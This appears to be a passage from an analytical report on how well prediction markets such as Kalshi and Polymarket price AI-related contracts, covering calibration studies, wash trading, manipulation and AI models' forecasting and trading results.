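The overall loss on cheap purchases becomes a gain when each event counts equally, because these purchases tended to have worse returns in events with many contracts. Markets on AI rankings often list a dozen or more companies, most of them priced at a few cents, so a reader who adds up the prices of all the unlikely companies may greatly overestimate the chance of a surprise winner.

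The Tech figures are uncertain. With each contract counted equally, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6% to a loss of 36%. With each dollar counted equally, it runs from a loss of 42% to a gain of 4%, so that estimate is consistent with no bias.

### How accuracy changes with topic and time

A contract's remaining life affects what its price means. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades in about 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. Le converted prices and outcomes to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and fitted this equation:

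Log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds implied by the price

If a is zero and b is 1, prices are well calibrated. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so unlikely events cost too much and likely ones too little. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme. The values of b for Kalshi were:

| Topic | 24 to 48 hours before closing | More than a month before closing |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.73 |
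| Sport | 1.08 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 0.96 |

In every topic except entertainment, prices more than a month before closing were too close to 50%. Political prices were too close to 50% at nearly every stage. If Kalshi's contract on AI regulation behaved like its other political contracts, its June 2026 price of 17% would correspond to a chance of about 6%. That conversion assumes a is zero. Also, many of the political contracts Le studied were about elections, which differ from bills in Congress. Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in b is noise.

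Applying the three studies to an AI contract gives a rough idea of what a low price could mean:

| Basis for the estimate | Chance at 5 cents | Chance at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| The price taken literally | 5% | 10% |
| Bürgi and colleagues, last ten days on Kalshi | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, Tech on Polymarket | 4% | 8% |
| Le, average for Kalshi more than a month before closing | 2% | 5% |

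All the corrections lower the estimated probability, so a 5-cent price on a contract about an AI company, bill or announcement is better read as "probably 2% to 4%". This is an average adjustment across many such contracts, and some 5-cent AI contracts will be underpriced.

### What the 2024 election showed

Much of Kalshi's and Polymarket's reputation comes from the 2024 US presidential election. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that both were more accurate on the national race than every forecaster who relied on polls. But one race isn't enough to tell which forecasts were better calibrated.

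*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the campaign. It found that 93% of markets on PredictIt, an older exchange that limited bet sizes, predicted outcomes better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, and opportunities to profit from those differences peaked in the final two weeks, when public attention was highest.

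The three percentages show that a large amount of money doesn't guarantee accuracy. PredictIt's traders weren't necessarily better, though, because some exchanges may have listed easier contracts than others. Asterisk found that higher volume went with higher accuracy only for contracts lasting 90 days or more. That is mildly encouraging for long AI contracts that attract a lot of money, but most attract little.

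### Fake volume and false prices

High volume is also easy to fake. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma, Kanoria and Sethi, 2025), a Columbia University study, estimated that wash trades made up about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over roughly three years, with a peak near 60% in December 2024. The researchers looked for wallets that rarely held a position for long and traded mostly with other wallets that behaved the same way. They scored the whole network repeatedly, so they could find rings of accounts as well as pairs.

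Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used a simpler test to clean their data. For each wallet, they squared the share of its trading done with each partner and added up the squares. A wallet with a single partner scores 1, and one that trades equally with two partners scores 0.5. They removed purchases by wallets scoring 0.5 or more. These were 18% of wallets but accounted for only 4% of the money spent. Someone trading in a circle with three of their own accounts would score 0.33 and pass, so this test probably misses much of what the Columbia researchers found.

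Wash trading doesn't necessarily distort the price. A person who buys from their own second account at the current price ends up with the same total shares and cash, apart from any fees, and gives nobody else a reason to change their offers. It mainly harms readers, who may trust a thinly traded AI contract because it appears to have attracted $100,000 in trades. But when a contract has a wide spread, Polymarket displays the last trade, so a single wash trade can set the displayed figure.

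Experiments suggest that the effect of deliberate price manipulation fades quickly in busy markets and slowly in quiet ones. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, made random trades in a small academic market on the 2000 US presidential election, and other traders soon brought prices back close to where they had been. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold. The effects had partly faded after 60 days but were still visible. Markets recovered better if they had more traders or an outside source of probabilities to compare with the price.

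Many AI contracts have few traders, like the quiet Manifold markets, and there is no equivalent of opinion polls for AGI or a new model's ranking.

Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) argues that large traders struggle to profit from manipulation because their own selling pushes the price back down. The largest bettor in the 2024 election, whom some had suspected of manipulation, moved the price towards the correct outcome. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) says, citing earlier research, that manipulators can even improve accuracy by attracting informed traders who bet against them.

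Both arguments assume that someone will trade against the manipulator and that the manipulator wants to make money on the contract. But a person who wants a headline about AGI, or who holds shares in an AI company, might accept losing a few hundred dollars to keep the price of a thinly traded contract high for a week.

### Does real money make forecasts better?

The best way to compare venues is to give them the same questions. *Crowds Believe in You* summarises research in which play-money markets forecast sporting events about as well as real-money markets, but real money improved accuracy on other events. Manifold's prices are well calibrated overall and about as accurate as those on traditional prediction markets. In a large forecasting tournament, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of people's stated probabilities, but that average is a low standard because platforms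 such as Metaculus combine forecasts in more sophisticated ways.

The paper studies an exception to Manifold's good record. Online markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, which suggests that a shared bias can persist if few informed traders bet against it.

Metaculus's 2023 review of its own record, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, found that its forecasts on AI questions were better than chance. Many of those questions had settled before the rapid progress of the past three years. Manifold's errors on FrontierMath, some too high and some too low, are more recent, but they concern one benchmark. Asterisk tried to compare Kalshi and Polymarket, which use real money, with Manifold and Metaculus, but found too few questions in common, so it is unknown whether real money has made forecasts about AI more accurate.

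### How well AI systems forecast and trade

AI systems can now trade on prediction markets themselves, so prices on AI contracts may partly reflect the opinions of AI models. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri tested whether such opinions are any good. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, asked ten models to forecast 150 Kalshi contracts at five points in each contract's life. The models could search the web for earlier information but did not see the price. The researchers compared each model with the market as follows:

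Skill = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ market's Brier score)

A score of 0.17 means the model's Brier score was 17% lower (better) than the market's. A negative score means the model did worse than the market.

| When or what the models forecast | Skill of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model overall | Models out of ten that beat the market |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the contract opened | +0.17 | 4 |
| Halfway through | −0.14 | 0 |
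| Just before it closed | −0.83 | 0 |
| When the price was 40 to 60 cents | +0.30 | 7 |
| Science and technology contracts | −0.15 | 0 |
| All forecasts | −0.07 | 0 |

The models did best when a contract was new or the market was undecided, which is true of many AI contracts. This suggests that AI traders might improve prices on those contracts, but none of the ten models beat the market on science and technology. That result is weak evidence in either direction, because each topic had only 30 contracts and the paper gives no margins of error.

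*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from 12 January 2026, in a set of markets that included AI model rankings. All six lost money, with returns from −16.0% to −30.8%. On Polymarket, where the same models traded from 9 February and could choose any contract, they lost 1.1% on average. Models that did more research did no better.

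Losing money doesn't prove a model forecasts badly. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, point out that profit also depends on timing and bet size. The models in Prediction Arena made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes and accepted offers already in the order book, so they paid the spread on each trade and often a fee. They may have made reasonable forecasts but traded on them too often.

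These results also date from late 2025 and early 2026. Several newer models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench by July, and in 2026 an AI system won a season of the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament. Winning one season depends partly on luck, but the trading losses of older models are a poor guide to how well current ones could trade. If many traders come to rely on the same few models, a market with hundreds of accounts could have only a handful of independent opinions.

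### Where the evidence stops applying to AI

Sport, cryptocurrency, finance and weather make up 93% of the Kalshi contracts in Le's data. Events in these categories happen every day, so traders soon learn whether they were wrong, and researchers quickly collect thousands of results. Contracts on this month's top AI model or this week's GPU rents are fairly similar, because they settle quickly on published figures and traders can learn from the previous round. The general accuracy studies are reasonable evidence about these AI contracts, with some allowance for thin trading and the bias in low-priced contracts.

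Traders get less feedback on AGI announcements and major AI laws. No AGI contract has settled as Yes, and traders who are wrong about 2030 won't find out for years. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts as a basic weakness of all AGI forecasting.

When Le left one topic out of the statistical model and tried to predict its calibration from the other five, the results were poor. Kalshi's accuracy on sport, cryptocurrency and the weather is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on politics, and AI could be just as different.

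The markets also need informed traders to correct everyone else. In the 2024 election, casual traders on Kalshi leaned towards the party that was popular where they lived, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. People with more than 100 trades did not, and they set the price. Such traders could also keep enthusiasm for AI from distorting the price of a busy contract, but a contract with a few thousand dollars of trading might attract only enthusiasts.

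More results won't soon show whether prediction markets are accurate on AI questions. Suppose the price of an AGI announcement implies a 13% chance each year. If that is right, the chance of five years without an announcement is 50% (0.87⁵). If the true figure is only 3% a year, the chance of five years without one is 86% (0.97⁵). Five years without an announcement would therefore favour the lower figure by less than 2 to 1.

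Listing more contracts would help less than it seems, because many of them depend on the same developments. If forecasting errors on n contracts have an average correlation of r, the number of independent results they are worth is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Forty AGI contracts with a correlation of 0.3 would be worth about three independent results.

### Could a thin market still beat an expert?

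A market is useful if it forecasts better than whatever a reader would otherwise rely on, even if it isn't well calibrated. The alternative is often one expert's opinion in an interview. That expert may never state a probability, has little to lose by being wrong, and may work for a company that benefits from the forecast. A market price is public and changes with the news, and anyone who knows better can profit by trading. AI experts also have a poor forecasting record, having given only an 8.6% chance to the Olympiad gold medal that AI systems won in 2025.

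Kalshi's thinly traded contracts offer some support for this reply. Bürgi and colleagues divided the Kalshi contracts they studied into five groups by volume. Their results imply that a 5-cent contract was about 2.2 cents too expensive in the thinnest group, where typical trading was under $2,000, and 1.5 cents too expensive in the busiest. Prices in the thinnest group were still informative. However, these were closing prices, set when the answer was often nearly known, whereas a thinly traded contract on AGI has years to run.

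A direct test would use AI questions that settle within a few months, such as those about release dates, rankings, benchmark scores and votes on bills. On a fixed day, researchers would record the bid-ask midpoint and spread on Kalshi or Polymarket, the forecast on Manifold or Metaculus, and the probabilities given by experts who had seen none of these. A second group of experts would see the market price before forecasting, to test whether they could improve on it. The researchers would then calculate Brier scores for all the forecasts on the same questions, grouping the questions by trading volume and time to settlement.

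Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that researchers need about 350 settled questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster whose Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's, and about 1,400 if the advantage is 0.01. At 30 suitable AI questions a month, the smaller test would take about a year and the larger one nearly four. Both would take longer in practice, because one model launch can decide a dozen questions at once, and those results aren't independent.
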